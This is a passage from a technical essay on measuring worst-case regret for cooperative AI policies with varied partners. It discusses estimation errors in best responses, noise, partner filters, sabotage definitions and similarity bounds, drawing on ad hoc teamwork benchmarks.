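That conclusion holds only relative to the independent responses, whose scores can also be too low. U* must be at least as high as the better figure in each row. The co-trained response therefore falls short of U* by at least 23 points with the partner from round 6, and the independent response by at least 29 points with the partner from round 7. The 95% intervals do not overlap in either row, so noise is unlikely to explain these differences. Two methods can have nearly the same average and both underestimate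 U* if each misses good strategies with different partners.

The two findings are compatible because *JaxAHT* compares best responses with policies that trained with many partners, while *ROTATE* compares two kinds of best response with each other. The partner from round 7 even supports *JaxAHT*'s finding, since training from scratch fell short there despite the doubled budget. Wang and colleagues' explanation is similar too. The co-trained responses also practised from situations that arise when the partner plays with the tested policy, so their training was more varied.

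*ROTATE* contains clearer evidence of underestimation in Asymmetric Advantages, where the regret measured during training stayed negative after the eighth round. True regret cannot be negative, so the supposed best responses were doing worse than the policy they were meant to beat. Each round trained a new partner and its best response from scratch for 6 million steps, while the tested policy carried over its training from earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the negative values partly to that policy's growing robustness and partly to too little training for the best responses.

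A negative measured regret is a useful sign of error, but a positive one can also be inaccurate. If a policy's true regret is 60 and the estimate of U* is 29 points too low, the measured regret is 31, which looks plausible.

Small mistakes in a best response probably matter less than a missed strategy. When Wang and colleagues made the co-trained responses' actions 10% random in Counter Circuit, the mean return fell only from 140.6 to 140.4. At 20%, it was still 136.0. A policy that makes small mistakes but has the right strategy can therefore give a good estimate of U*, so errors of 20 or 30 points suggest that training missed a better strategy.

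### How an underestimate changes the ranking

If every estimate of U* were too low by the same amount, all worst-case regrets would fall by that amount and the ranking would not change. Uneven errors can change the ranking. In the example of the invented policies X, Y and Z, a trained best response might reach only 70 with partner 2, where the true U* is 100.

| Estimate of U* with partner 2 | X's worst-case regret | Y's worst-case regret | Z's worst-case regret |
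| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (the true value) | 50 | **25** | 60 |
| 70 (from the trained best response) | **20** | 25 | 60 |
| 75 (raised to the best return on record) | **25** | **25** | 60 |

The low estimate leaves out most of X's regret with partner 2, so X ranks ahead of Y. It also gives Y a regret of −5 with that partner, which shows that the estimate is too low. Raising it to 75, Y's own return, removes the negative value, but X and Y then tie even though X's true worst-case regret is twice Y's.

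The explanation in *JaxAHT* suggests that such errors will be largest with partners that are hard to learn to work with. The tested policy may well have its largest regret with those same partners, so underestimates can hide the failures that worst-case regret is meant to detect.

If no estimate of U* is more than *e* points too low, then no policy's true worst-case regret is more than *e* points above its measured one. Two policies will also be ranked correctly if their true worst-case regrets differ by more than *e*. Errors in Counter Circuit reached 29 points, so a lead of 10 or 20 points there would not reliably show which policy has lower worst-case regret. Villin and colleagues suspect that rough best responses also weakened their regret-based training in the kitchen.

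### Why noise inflates the maximum

Random error has the opposite effect and tends to inflate the estimate of worst-case regret. Suppose a policy has a true regret of 50 with each of 20 partners, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and taking the maximum selects one of the high ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the expected estimate of worst-case regret is about 69.

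The next table shows the expected result for different numbers of partners, all with a true regret of 50.

| Standard error of each estimate | 5 partners | 20 partners | 100 partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 61.6 | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| 2.5 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 56.3 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. Adding partners makes a test more thorough, but it also inflates the measured worst-case regret further unless the developer runs more episodes with each partner.

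Noise inflates measured worst-case regret more for some policies than for others. Suppose a second policy has a regret of 60 with one partner and 10 with the other 19. Its true worst-case regret is higher than the first policy's 50. With a standard error of 10, however, its measured figure would average about 60, because its regrets with the other partners are too low for noise to raise them above the highest one. The first policy would average 69 and look worse. This is a problem because policies trained to minimise worst-case regret often have similar regrets with several partners, so noise tends to inflate their figures more.

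A developer can remove most of the inflation by using one batch of episodes to identify the worst partner, then reporting the regret measured in a fresh batch with that partner. In the example with 20 equal regrets, the fresh estimate averages 50. When the regrets differ, the developer sometimes picks the wrong partner from the first batch, so the fresh estimate tends to be slightly low. Reporting it next to the original maximum, which tends to be high, gives readers a range.

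The same precaution applies to U* when it is the highest of many measured returns. If ten policies are equally good with a partner, the highest of their ten measured returns will probably be too high by chance. Running new episodes with the winning policy gives a less biased estimate.

In some tests this noise is fairly small. For best responses in Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues report intervals that correspond to standard errors of about 1 to 4 points. They tested policies with 11 partners in that kitchen, so independent errors of 4 points in the regrets would add at most about 6 points to the maximum. The 23-point and 29-point errors in U* are a bigger concern.

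Differences between training runs can be larger. Villin and colleagues trained each method three times, and the standard error of the mean worst-case regret reached 28.4 points in their kitchen tests. More test episodes would not reduce the part of this variation that comes from training. Only more training runs can show whether one method reliably produces a lower worst-case regret than another.

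When a method is trained several times, researchers should find each run's maximum regret across partners before averaging over runs. Suppose three runs produce three policies, each with a regret of 60 with a different one of three partners and zero with the other two. Averaging over runs first gives a regret of 20 with every partner, so the worst case appears to be 20. But a developer would deploy only one of the policies, and each has a worst-case regret of 60.

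### How a new rival can reverse the order

Estimating U* from known policies also makes worst-case regret depend on which policies happen to exist. Suppose the U* of 20 with partner 3 was only the best return on record, and a new method then scores 60 with that partner. The estimate of U* rises to 60, and every earlier policy's regret with partner 3 rises by 40, even though those policies haven't changed.

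| | Regret with partner 1 | Regret with partner 2 | Regret with partner 3, before | Regret with partner 3, after | Worst-case regret, before | Worst-case regret, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 50 | 8 | 48 | 50 | **50** |
| Y | 25 | 25 | 15 | 55 | **25** | 55 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Y now ranks below X, although neither policy has changed. Even a poor new method can cause this. If it scores only 10 with partners 1 and 2, its worst-case regret is 90, the highest of the four, but its result with partner 3 still reverses the order of X and Y.

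In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, the choice among four options can change when one of the rejected options becomes unavailable. Many people find this unreasonable, since a rejected option seems irrelevant to the choice among the others.

A true U* avoids the problem because it is the maximum over every possible policy, including those nobody has built. If some policy can score 60 with partner 3, the true U* was at least 60 from the start. The estimate of 20 and the ranking that put Y ahead of X were already wrong before the new method appeared. The true U* changes only if the task changes or the agents gain new abilities, for example if an engineer gives a warehouse robot a second arm.

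When U* is estimated, researchers need to publish the estimate for each partner and recalculate older scores whenever it rises. Otherwise, a policy scored last year may appear more robust than a new one because its regret was measured against a lower estimate. Researchers also need to search about equally hard for good responses to each partner. Otherwise, a team could train a specialist for the one partner with whom a rival's policy does badly, raising the rival's measured regret without improving its own policy. The higher estimate would be correct, but U* would still be underestimated for less studied partners.

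### Cheaper reference scores

*JaxAHT* suggests starting best-response training from a capable policy instead of from scratch, which it describes as untried in ad hoc teamwork. The tested policy could be the starting point. If the developer continues training it with a single partner and keeps the best version, the estimate of U* cannot fall below the tested policy's own return, apart from noise. The improvement is then a lower limit on the tested policy's regret, though continued training may not discover a completely different convention.

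Another option is the return that a partner achieves with a familiar teammate. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the score of two copies of a human imitator playing together. None of the seven methods they tested matched this score in any of the five kitchens, and the closest reached 89% of it, so the reference was high enough to reveal shortfalls.

Training a separate best response for each partner is far less practical when the tested policies are large language models. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, use each model's own performance as the reference instead. They tested 18 models on 240 tasks, including medical cases, coding and negotiations. Each task has three versions:

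- **Alone:** the model has all the facts and works by itself.
- **Baseline:** the model works in a small team with a scripted teammate who behaves well.
- **Test:** the scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping back an important fact.

A model's score covers only the tasks it passes alone, so that a lack of basic ability isn't mistaken for poor teamwork. The models' scores therefore cover different sets of tasks, with 238 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 129 for gpt-oss-120b. Wu and colleagues also estimated the scores on a common set of tasks and found little change.

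Comparing the three versions helps to locate a failure. In negotiations where the best result is the split worth most to the whole team, five leading models found that split in 100% of runs alone, 84% with a well-behaved teammate, and only 14% with a teammate who pressed for a worse split and threatened to leave.

The drop from baseline to test resembles regret, but it is measured from a different reference point for each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 39.4% in the test and gpt-oss-120b only 19.1%, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro had the slightly larger drop (46.6 points compared with 45.5) because its baseline was much higher. Ranking the models by drop would therefore put gpt-oss-120b ahead, even though its test score was about half as high.

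Calculating regret requires knowing U*, the best result that any model could achieve with the difficult teammate. A model's success when working alone does not establish U*, because the teammate might make success impossible. In this benchmark, however, the scripted teammate stops pushing or shares the missing fact if the model responds well. If the best split is always attainable in the negotiations, U* is 100%, and the leading models' average regret there is 86 percentage points, compared with a drop of 70.

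## Which partners should count towards the worst case

Worst-case regret, even when computed exactly, covers only the partners in the test. Leaving out partner 2 cut the worst-case regret of the hypothetical policy X from 50 to 8, and a reader who saw only the 8 could not tell that a partner had been left out.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing partners. Villin and colleagues call their own method of constructing scenarios arbitrary. *JaxAHT* notes that the field has lacked standard test partners, so researchers design their own, do little to check how varied these partners are, and get results that can't be compared across papers.

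For *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues gathered candidate partners from hand-written programs, ordinary reinforcement learning, and a method that looks for incompatible partners. They measured variety by the scores that test partners achieved with one another, and dropped candidates that added none. But two partners with similar scores may react differently to a new policy, so this pruning could remove the worst case.

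Wang and colleagues also assume that test partners are competent and act in good faith. Both assumptions exclude partners that a developer may never meet, but can also exclude some that matter.

### Partners who achieve little with anyone

Partners with whom every policy earns the same return do not affect worst-case regret. The training method in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) relies on this. It searches for partners with whom the learning policy has high regret, and so avoids partners with whom no policy can do well.

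Regret does not screen out partners who allow a little success, however. Wang and colleagues show this with a game of one move, in which the tested policy chooses action A or B:

| | Strong partner | Weak partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action A | 5 | 1 |
| Action B | 5 | 0 |

The team earns 5 points with the strong partner whatever the policy does, so the policy's regret with that partner is 0. If the policy chooses A with probability p, its regret with the weak partner is 1 − p. Unless the policy always chooses A, a search for the highest regret will therefore pick the weak partner, with whom every policy gets its lowest return.

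This is a bigger problem for training than for testing. In a test, a policy that chooses B loses a point with the weak partner, so a regret of 1 is correct. In training, a program that generates partners by maximising regret could keep producing weak ones, and the policy would get little practice with partners who reward good coordination.

### Requiring a minimum level of competence

Wang and colleagues call a partner competent if it can achieve a return of at least K with a best response, meaning that the scenario's U* is at least K. With K = 2, only the strong partner is competent. The non-degenerative condition of Villin and colleagues excludes partners with whom all policies score the same, so it would exclude the strong partner and keep the weak one.

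When training partners, Wang and colleagues add a reward for competence. The partner maximises

regret of the tested policy + w × U*

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. Let H be the highest return that any partner can reach with its best response, and L the lowest return that any partner can produce with the tested policy. Wang and colleagues prove that a partner that maximises this sum must satisfy

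U* ≥ (w × H + L) / (w + 1)

Regret is never negative, so a partner who allows the return H scores at least w × H on the sum. The maximising partner must score at least as much, and its regret is at most U* − L. Therefore (w + 1) × U* − L ≥ w × H, and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the best possible team in a kitchen earns H = 200 points and the worst partner can hold the tested policy to L = 0. A weight of 1 guarantees partners with a U* of at least 100, and a weight of 3 raises this to 150. To guarantee a U* of at least K, the developer needs a weight of at least (K − L) / (H − K), which grows without limit as K approaches H.

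The formula can give a larger weight than necessary. In the game with actions A and B, if the tested policy always chooses B, the formula gives a weight of ⅔ to guarantee a U* of at least 2. But the strong partner scores higher than the weak one at any weight w above ¼, because the strong partner scores 5w and the weak one scores 1 + w.

The guarantee applies only to a partner that maximises the sum, and training may not find one. In the food-gathering game, 2 of the 30 partners that Wang and colleagues generated ended up standing idle and scored zero with everyone, although their training included a reward for competence.

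In three of the six tasks, including Counter Circuit, training with an intermediate weight on competence produced the policies that did best with new partners. Higher weights worked best in the other three.

### Partners who spoil the task after a mismatch

A partner can be competent by this definition and still ruin the task when paired with almost any other player. Chaudhary and colleagues describe partners that learn a handshake, a set of moves that a familiar teammate will respond to correctly. If the other player responds incorrectly, the partner starts working against the team.

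In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) found such behavior in Cramped Room. They tested two methods that train partners to score well with their own teammates and badly with others. Partners trained with one method scored 240 with their own teammates and 1.25 with others, while those trained with the other scored 220 and 2. Recordings showed the partners standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish, although the scores alone could suggest incompatible conventions.

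A small game from *ROTATE* makes the effect on regret easy to calculate. In each of five rounds, two players each choose H, T or S. They earn 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends.

A forgiving partner always plays H, while a spoiling partner plays H until the other player does something else, then plays S. A policy can earn at most 5 with either partner. A policy that opens with T and then switches to H earns 4 with the forgiving partner. With the spoiling partner, it earns 0 in the first round and −1 in the second, so its regret is 6.

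Now suppose the test also includes the matching partner for T, so the policy cannot know which opening is right.

| Pair of partners | Return after a correct opening | Return after a wrong opening | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgiving | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Spoiling | 5 | −1 | 3 |

A policy reaches these minimum values by opening with H or T with equal probability, then following its partner's choice. With the spoiling pair, it cannot make up for a wrong first guess by playing well afterwards. Including such partners can therefore hide differences between policies that adapt well and those that adapt badly.

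### Two definitions of sabotage

Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective used to train a partner. An objective gives an incentive to sabotage if the partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the tested policy. A partner is incompetent in a situation if no teammate could do well with it from that point on.

A partner's behavior alone doesn't show whether it is sabotage. For example, a robot chef in a narrow kitchen might cook well but stop for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. This behavior could come from a designer who wanted a safe robot or from a training method that rewarded the robot for causing regret, and only the second case counts as sabotage.

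Lauffer and colleagues also trace sabotage to the training objective, but they define self-sabotage as behavior that this objective causes against the agent's own interest in the game. To prevent it, they require the partner to be rational, which means it must be a best response to at least one policy the other player might use.

Neither requirement implies the other. The spoiling partner that starts with H is a best response to a player that always chooses H, so it meets the rationality requirement. But it fails the requirement to be competent in every situation, because nobody can earn anything with it after a mismatch.

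The reverse happens in one of Lauffer and colleagues' own examples. A partner's action C earns 1 point with one teammate and 0 with another, while action D earns 0.9 and −1 with the same two. D is worse with both, so a rational partner would never choose it. But a partner that always plays D can still earn 0.9 with the right teammate, so it passes any competence threshold up to 0.9.

### Testing the incentive to sabotage

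The ordinary regret objective measures regret over whole episodes. A partner that maximises it can spoil the game after a mismatch without lowering its best response's score, because that best response never causes a mismatch. Adding a reward for U* doesn't remove this incentive, since U* also describes play from the start of an episode.

Wang and colleagues therefore also measure regret and competence starting from the middle of episodes. They let the partner play with the tested policy for a while, then replace the tested policy with the partner's best response and reward the partner for the return that follows. A partner that gives up after a mismatch now loses reward. They call regret measured this way per-state regret, and the ordinary version per-trajectory regret.

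In the game with H, T and S, the players can reach 341 situations in which the game is still going, counting the opening position and every history of one to four rounds without S. Wang and colleagues trained partners on each objective and measured how often they chose S in each situation. Partners trained on plain per-trajectory regret chose S almost every time in more than a third of the situations, while those trained on per-state regret with competence rewards almost never chose it in any of them.

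The competence rewards mattered as well. The next table gives the average probability of choosing S for several settings.

| Regret objective | Where the partner earns a reward for competence | Weight | Average probability of S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-state | Situations reached with the tested policy | 3 | 0 |
| Per-state | Situations reached with the best response | 5 | 0.08 |
| Per-trajectory | Start of the episode | 5 | 0.21 |

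The reward works best in situations that the tested policy brings about, where the partner would otherwise gain from spoiling. Even so, Wang and colleagues' guarantee for per-state regret applies only to an average over the situations that come up, so the partner could still give up in a rare one.

Sabotage is unusually easy in this game because one move ends cooperation for good. In the kitchens and the food-gathering game, rewarding competence only from the start often seems to be enough. Doing so narrowed the gap between policies trained on per-trajectory regret and those trained on per-state regret in four of six tasks.

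### Partners with conflicting conventions

A useful filter should keep partners who are reasonable but follow a different convention. Lauffer and colleagues found such a partner by searching only among rational partners for one that would make a fixed self-play policy do badly in Cramped Room. The policy moved clockwise and scored 240 with a copy of itself. It scored 4.6 with a partner that moved counterclockwise, because each cook waited for the other to move. If a more flexible cook could also reach 240 with that partner, the policy's regret was about 235, or nearly 12 soups.

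Conflicting conventions can also make some regret unavoidable. In the two-object task, where one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5. We can learn little from this minimum about how well a policy adapts, because the task ends after one move. If the policy played ten rounds with the same partner and saw the result of each, it would have a chance to adapt.

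| Tested policy | Worst-case regret, one round | Worst-case regret, ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the second object | 1 | 10 |
| Guesses again in every round | 0.5 | 5 |
| Guesses once, then takes the object its partner leaves | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that learns from the first round loses an average of 0.5 points out of 10. No policy can have a lower worst-case regret, because the first move has to be a guess. The policy that keeps guessing loses an average of 5 points.

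Worst-case regret should therefore be read against the lowest value that any single policy could reach with the same partners. In symbols, this floor is

R_floor(Σ) = min over all policies π of R_max(π, Σ)

The floor is 0.5 in both versions of the task. A regret of 5 over ten rounds is 4.5 above the floor, and all of that excess comes from failing to learn. Subtracting the floor shows how much a policy could still improve, and it does not change the ranking of policies tested with the same partners.

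*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines irreducible regret as the expected regret that remains even for the best policy for a given mix of environments. It also allows the comparison to be limited to certain policies, which can change the answer considerably. Policies without memory cannot use the result of the first round, so their lowest possible worst-case regret over ten rounds is 5. A developer who can add memory should use the floor of 0.5 instead.

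In larger games, nobody knows the floor exactly. The lowest worst-case regret measured so far is an upper limit on it, provided the estimates of U* are accurate. If the best known policy has a worst-case regret of 60, the floor could be anywhere from 0 to 60, so further training may or may not help.

Removing one of two conflicting partners would lower the floor, but it would defeat the purpose of the test. With only the partner that takes the first object, a policy that always takes the second has zero regret, even though it fails every time with the partner the tester left out.

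### When unavoidable regret takes over training

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses mazes to demonstrate regret stagnation, in which training keeps returning to the worst cases although the policy has nothing left to learn from them. Two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

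In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so even an agent that always fails has a regret of at most 0.9. A method that picks the mazes with the highest regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped ones, so the agent hardly ever practises on ordinary mazes. In the experiment, agents trained this way did poorly on ordinary mazes.

A second experiment used 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent gained 1 point for pulling the correct lever and lost 1 point for pulling any other. When the agent couldn't see which lever was correct, the rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Guessing in that case gives an average regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret when the answer is visible is 2. Training on the highest regret produced agents that failed even when they could see the answer.

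The paper's remedy is to train in stages. The first stage finds a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret and fixes that policy's behavior in every situation that could arise in the worst cases. The next stage minimises worst-case regret over the remaining cases without changing the fixed behavior, and the process then repeats. The original guarantee still holds, and regret elsewhere can only stay the same or fall. In the lever experiment, agents trained this way always chose the correct lever when they could see it.

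Applied to partners, the method would first fix how a policy guesses when partners give no sign of their convention, then train the policy to use the information that other partners provide. This works only where the policy can tell the cases apart. The algorithm also needs to know which sequences of events are possible in each case. This is easy to calculate in these experiments but may be impractical elsewhere.

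The experiments were designed to include a lot of irreducible regret. According to the paper, however, stalled training has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could often do well everywhere and partly because rough estimates of regret lessen the problem.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes learnability, a common alternative to regret. For tasks that end in success or failure, learnability equals p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. It is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. With 64 hidden levers, guessing gives a learnability of only about 0.015, so training would shift to other tasks.

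Learnability would not help in the two-object task. A policy that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25, even though the policy cannot do better with both partners. A success rate near one half can mean either that a policy is still learning or that it has to guess.

Wang and colleagues take the simpler precaution of giving the policy equal practice with every partner generated so far, because they worry that concentrating on the worst partners would mean practising mainly with those whose conventions conflict. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also samples partners equally, but for a different reason. Giving difficult partners more weight can improve robustness, but choosing which ones to emphasise could bring extra prior knowledge into a comparison between training methods.

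### What a filter can hide

If every possible partner counts, a developer may learn nothing from the worst one. Lauffer and colleagues trained seven policies for a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and score when their coins match. They searched for partners that would lower each policy's return. An unrestricted search found partners that collected no coins, so all seven policies scored zero.

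When Lauffer and colleagues instead searched for high regret only among rational partners, they could see which policy was more robust. A policy trained by self-play scored 0.16, while one trained with their regret-based method scored 0.84.

The type of search also mattered. A search among rational partners for the lowest return gave the self-play policy a score of 0.96, so a developer who ran only that search would have missed the weakness and thought the policy robust.

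Chaudhary and colleagues consider only partners that a generative model can produce. They train the model on recorded games between simulated cooperative agents, then freeze it and search among those partners. They argue that the model cannot produce saboteurs because it learned only from cooperative play. For the same reason, it may be unable to produce clumsy or stubborn partners if the recorded agents never behaved that way.

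Human partners are often less capable than a filter requires. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that people rarely act like optimal planners. It proposes that a household robot should use completed chores to work out what its partner can and cannot do, then plan later chores around that. A test that excludes less capable partners could not show whether a robot does this well.

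Teammates at work do not always act in good faith either. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues includes teammates who falsify a result and ask the model to go along, or who become upset and withdraw while holding a key fact. When a teammate falsifies a result, a good response is to report the facts to whoever is accountable for the result. Excluding such teammates because they do not share the team's goals would remove the behavior that the benchmark is meant to test.

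When returns cannot be negative, a competence filter can hide only regrets below K, because every partner it excludes has a U* below K. In the kitchen, a threshold of 40 points can hide a shortfall of at most two soups per episode. If the measured worst-case regret is 40 or higher, the filter has not changed it.

This limit depends on knowing U*. Suppose a partner could earn 200 points with the right teammate, but the best response that researchers have trained earns only 30. A threshold of 40 would exclude this partner as incompetent, even though a tested policy could have a regret of up to 200 with it. The limit also applies only to points, and losing a few points can still do serious harm.

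A filter for good faith has no similar limit, since a partner that spoils the task after a mismatch can have a very high U*. In the robot chef example, a developer might reasonably leave out a partner that learned to stop in order to cause regret. But a real kitchen could contain a robot that stops in the same way for safety reasons, and a policy that keeps crowding it would halt the work every time.

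Testers can reduce the risk by setting the rules for exclusion before they see any results and by reporting results for excluded partners separately. Suppose a policy has a worst-case regret of 20 with ordinary partners and 180 with a robot that makes safety stops. Reporting only one figure would hide either the serious failure with the robot or how well the policy does with everyone else. If both are reported, a developer whose kitchen has no such robot can use the first figure, and a developer whose kitchen has one can train the policy to keep its distance from the robot.

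## Whether the tested worst case holds for untested partners and for people

Once deployed, a policy will meet partners that were not in the test. A developer can still learn something from its measured worst-case regret if each new partner behaves much like a tested one. Villin and colleagues calculate how far the regret can exceed the measured value in that case.

### A limit based on similarity

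The distance between two partners is, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any one situation. It reaches its maximum of 2 if, in at least one situation, the two never choose the same action. In scenarios with several partners, the totals for each partner are added together.

A set of tested scenarios Σ is an ε-net of a larger set S if every scenario in S lies within a distance ε of one in Σ. Here S stands for the scenarios that the policy could meet in use. For any fixed policy π,

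R_max(π, S) ≤ R_max(π, Σ) + εT²‖ρ‖

where T is the number of steps in an episode and ‖ρ‖ is the size of the largest reward in a single step. The proof imagines replacing a tested partner with a real one within ε of it:

1. In any one step, the replacement changes the policy's expected reward by at most ε‖ρ‖.
2. It can also change which situation comes next. The probabilities of the possible next situations change by at most ε in total, and each remaining step is worth at most ‖ρ‖. With k steps left, counting the current one, both effects together come to at most εk‖ρ‖.
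3. Adding this up over the episode limits the change in the policy's return to about εT²‖ρ‖/2.
4. The best achievable return, U*, cannot change by more than this either, because no policy's return does. Regret is U* minus the policy's return, so it changes by at most twice as much.

The sum in step 3 should be T(T + 1)/2 rather than T²/2, because the published formula wrongly treats the difference in the last step as zero. The margin for regret should therefore be εT(T + 1)‖ρ‖ if rewards can be negative. The published margin is correct for games without negative rewards, including both games that Villin and colleagues used, because the changes in steps 1 and 2 are then only half as large.

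Villin and colleagues state the result for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret on Σ, but the proof works for any policy, however it was chosen. Every real scenario has a tested neighbour, where the policy's regret is at most R_max(π, Σ), and its regret in the real scenario is higher by at most the margin. The same reasoning applies to a policy trained by self-play.

The average return over the tested partners has no such guarantee, because all the real partners might resemble the one with whom the policy does worst. The invented policy X averaged 54 over its three partners, but it would average about 12 if every real partner were like partner 3. If a developer knew what share of real partners was close to each tested one, an average weighted by those shares would carry over to the real partners, with half the margin required for regret.

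### A margin larger than the game

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, each game had three rounds and the largest reward was 5, so the margin is 0.5 × 9 × 5 = 22.5 points. Nobody can earn more than 15 points in this game, so regret cannot exceed 15 and the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible regret. Using the smaller changes that apply to non-negative rewards lowers the margin to 15, which is still too large to rule any out.

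The measured change was far smaller, with the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret rising only from 3.79 with its training partners to 4.35 with the 512 test partners. Villin and colleagues repeated the test with larger and smaller values of ε. As the test partners became less like the training partners, the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret rose only slightly, while the best response to the training population lost the most performance. They ran this comparison once, so small differences between the policies could be due to chance.

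The margin is so large because the proof allows for the possibility that changing one action eliminates all later reward. That can happen with a partner that spoils the task after a mismatch, but in many games the players can recover. The margin also grows with the length of the game. For a kitchen episode of 400 steps with a largest reward of 20, it is 3.2 million times ε. To guarantee that regret rises by no more than the reward for one soup, a developer would need a tested partner within 0.00000625 of every real one. The probability of any action could then differ between the two partners by no more than about three in a million.

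The measured figures, by contrast, can understate the worst case, because random neighbours seldom include the most harmful one. For example, always cooperating has a regret of 3 with the partner that always cooperates. Suppose a neighbour of that partner defects almost a quarter of the time after the policy cooperates, but never after it defects. Always defecting still earns 15 with this neighbour, while always cooperating earns only a little over 10, so the regret is almost 5. If the neighbour instead defected equally often in every situation, the regret would stay at 3.

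If the next partner is drawn by the same random process as the 512, the chance that it produces a higher regret than all of them is at most 1 in 513. This helps a developer whose future partners really are drawn that way, but it doesn't limit how high the regret could be with a rare bad partner.

Building an ε-net is also hard. In the three-round game, a partner that never randomises makes seven choices: its opening move, its reply to each of two possible first moves, and its reply to each of four possible pairs of moves. These choices allow 128 different partners, any two of which are at a distance of 2, so a net with ε = 0.5 would need a separate test partner near each one. Villin and colleagues had a net with nine partners because they drew the test partners from around those nine.

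For some untested partners, the tested worst case holds without any added margin. Suppose a new partner copies one of the tested partners in each episode, chosen at random. Even the best policy for this partner has to infer which one it is copying, so U* with the new partner is at most the average of the U* values with the partners it copies. Regret with the new partner is therefore at most the average regret with those partners and cannot exceed the tested worst case, even if the new partner is far from all of them in distance.

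### Choosing partners by the response they require

Distance can overstate the differences between partners. The two tit-for-tats differ only in their opening move, which puts them at a distance of 2, yet always cooperating has a regret of 1 with both. Grouping partners by which behavior works well with them can let a test cover a wider range of partners while using only a few.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2024) bases its training method on minimum coverage sets. A coverage set is a collection of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. Rahman and colleagues point out that a policy is robust even to partners the developer does not know about if it can imitate every member of the set and tell which one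 is the best response to its current partner.

In the two-object task, a partner can take the first object with any probability from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many partners. One of two policies is always a best response, because taking the second object is best with partners who usually take the first, and taking the first is best with the rest. Testing with just the partner who always takes the first object and the partner who always takes the second gives the true worst-case regret over all these partners, since every other partner is a random mixture of those two.

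In other games, partners with the same best response can produce very different regrets. In the game with actions H, T and S, always playing H is a best response to both the forgiving partner and the spoiling one. A policy that opens with T and then switches to H has a regret of 1 with the forgiving partner and 6 with the spoiling one. A tester who kept only one partner for each best response might drop the spoiling partner and miss most of the possible regret.

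*ZSC-Eval* applies the idea to the choice of test partners. Wang and colleagues train many candidate partners, each with the game's own reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events. Keeping the game's reward discourages sabotage, and limits on the bonuses rule out very strange behavior. They train a best response alongside each candidate and count how often each event occurs when that best response plays.

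These counts give every best response a profile. For any group of candidates, Wang and colleagues calculate the determinant of a table of similarities between the profiles. The determinant is zero if two profiles are the same and rises as the profiles become more different. The selection program samples many groups, favoring those with high determinants, and keeps the group with the highest. Wang and colleagues then add earlier versions of the selected partners that achieve about half the return, so that the test covers different levels of skill. Selecting candidates by their own behavior, instead of by their best responses, produced groups that required less varied responses.

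The method depends on someone listing the right events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes careful work, that the list is hard to make complete, and that rewards for events may not describe every partner a policy will meet.

*JaxAHT* combines partners from hand-written programs, four training methods (including one by Rahman and colleagues) and recorded human play. It checks their variety in two ways. The first pairs every partner with the best responses trained for all the others. Best responses mostly did better with their own partner, but some also did well with others, especially partners of the same type. Two partners might need separate best responses only because those responses are fragile, so the second check compares recordings of play. A network trained to recognise each pair from its play placed most pairs in distinct groups.

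Both checks show that the tested partners differ from one another. But a worst-case guarantee needs evidence that every real partner is similar to a tested one, and a varied set can still leave out some kinds of partner entirely.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with partners produced by reinforcement learning, then tested them with hand-written ones. The policies are sequence models meant to adapt to a partner using the record of play so far, but they often did worse than random baselines. They also failed in unfamiliar kitchens, so the change of partner may not be the only cause of the poor results.

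### Does the worst case predict results with imitated people?

In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods with 9 to 13 artificial partners per task and with a human proxy, a program that imitates human play. The proxy was not one of the artificial partners, so the results with it are a small test of whether the worst case carries over. The paper reports shares of a reference return instead of regrets. In each cell below, the first number is the lowest share of the best achievable return that the method reached with any artificial partner. The second is its return with the proxy, as a share of what two copies of the proxy achieve together.

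| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
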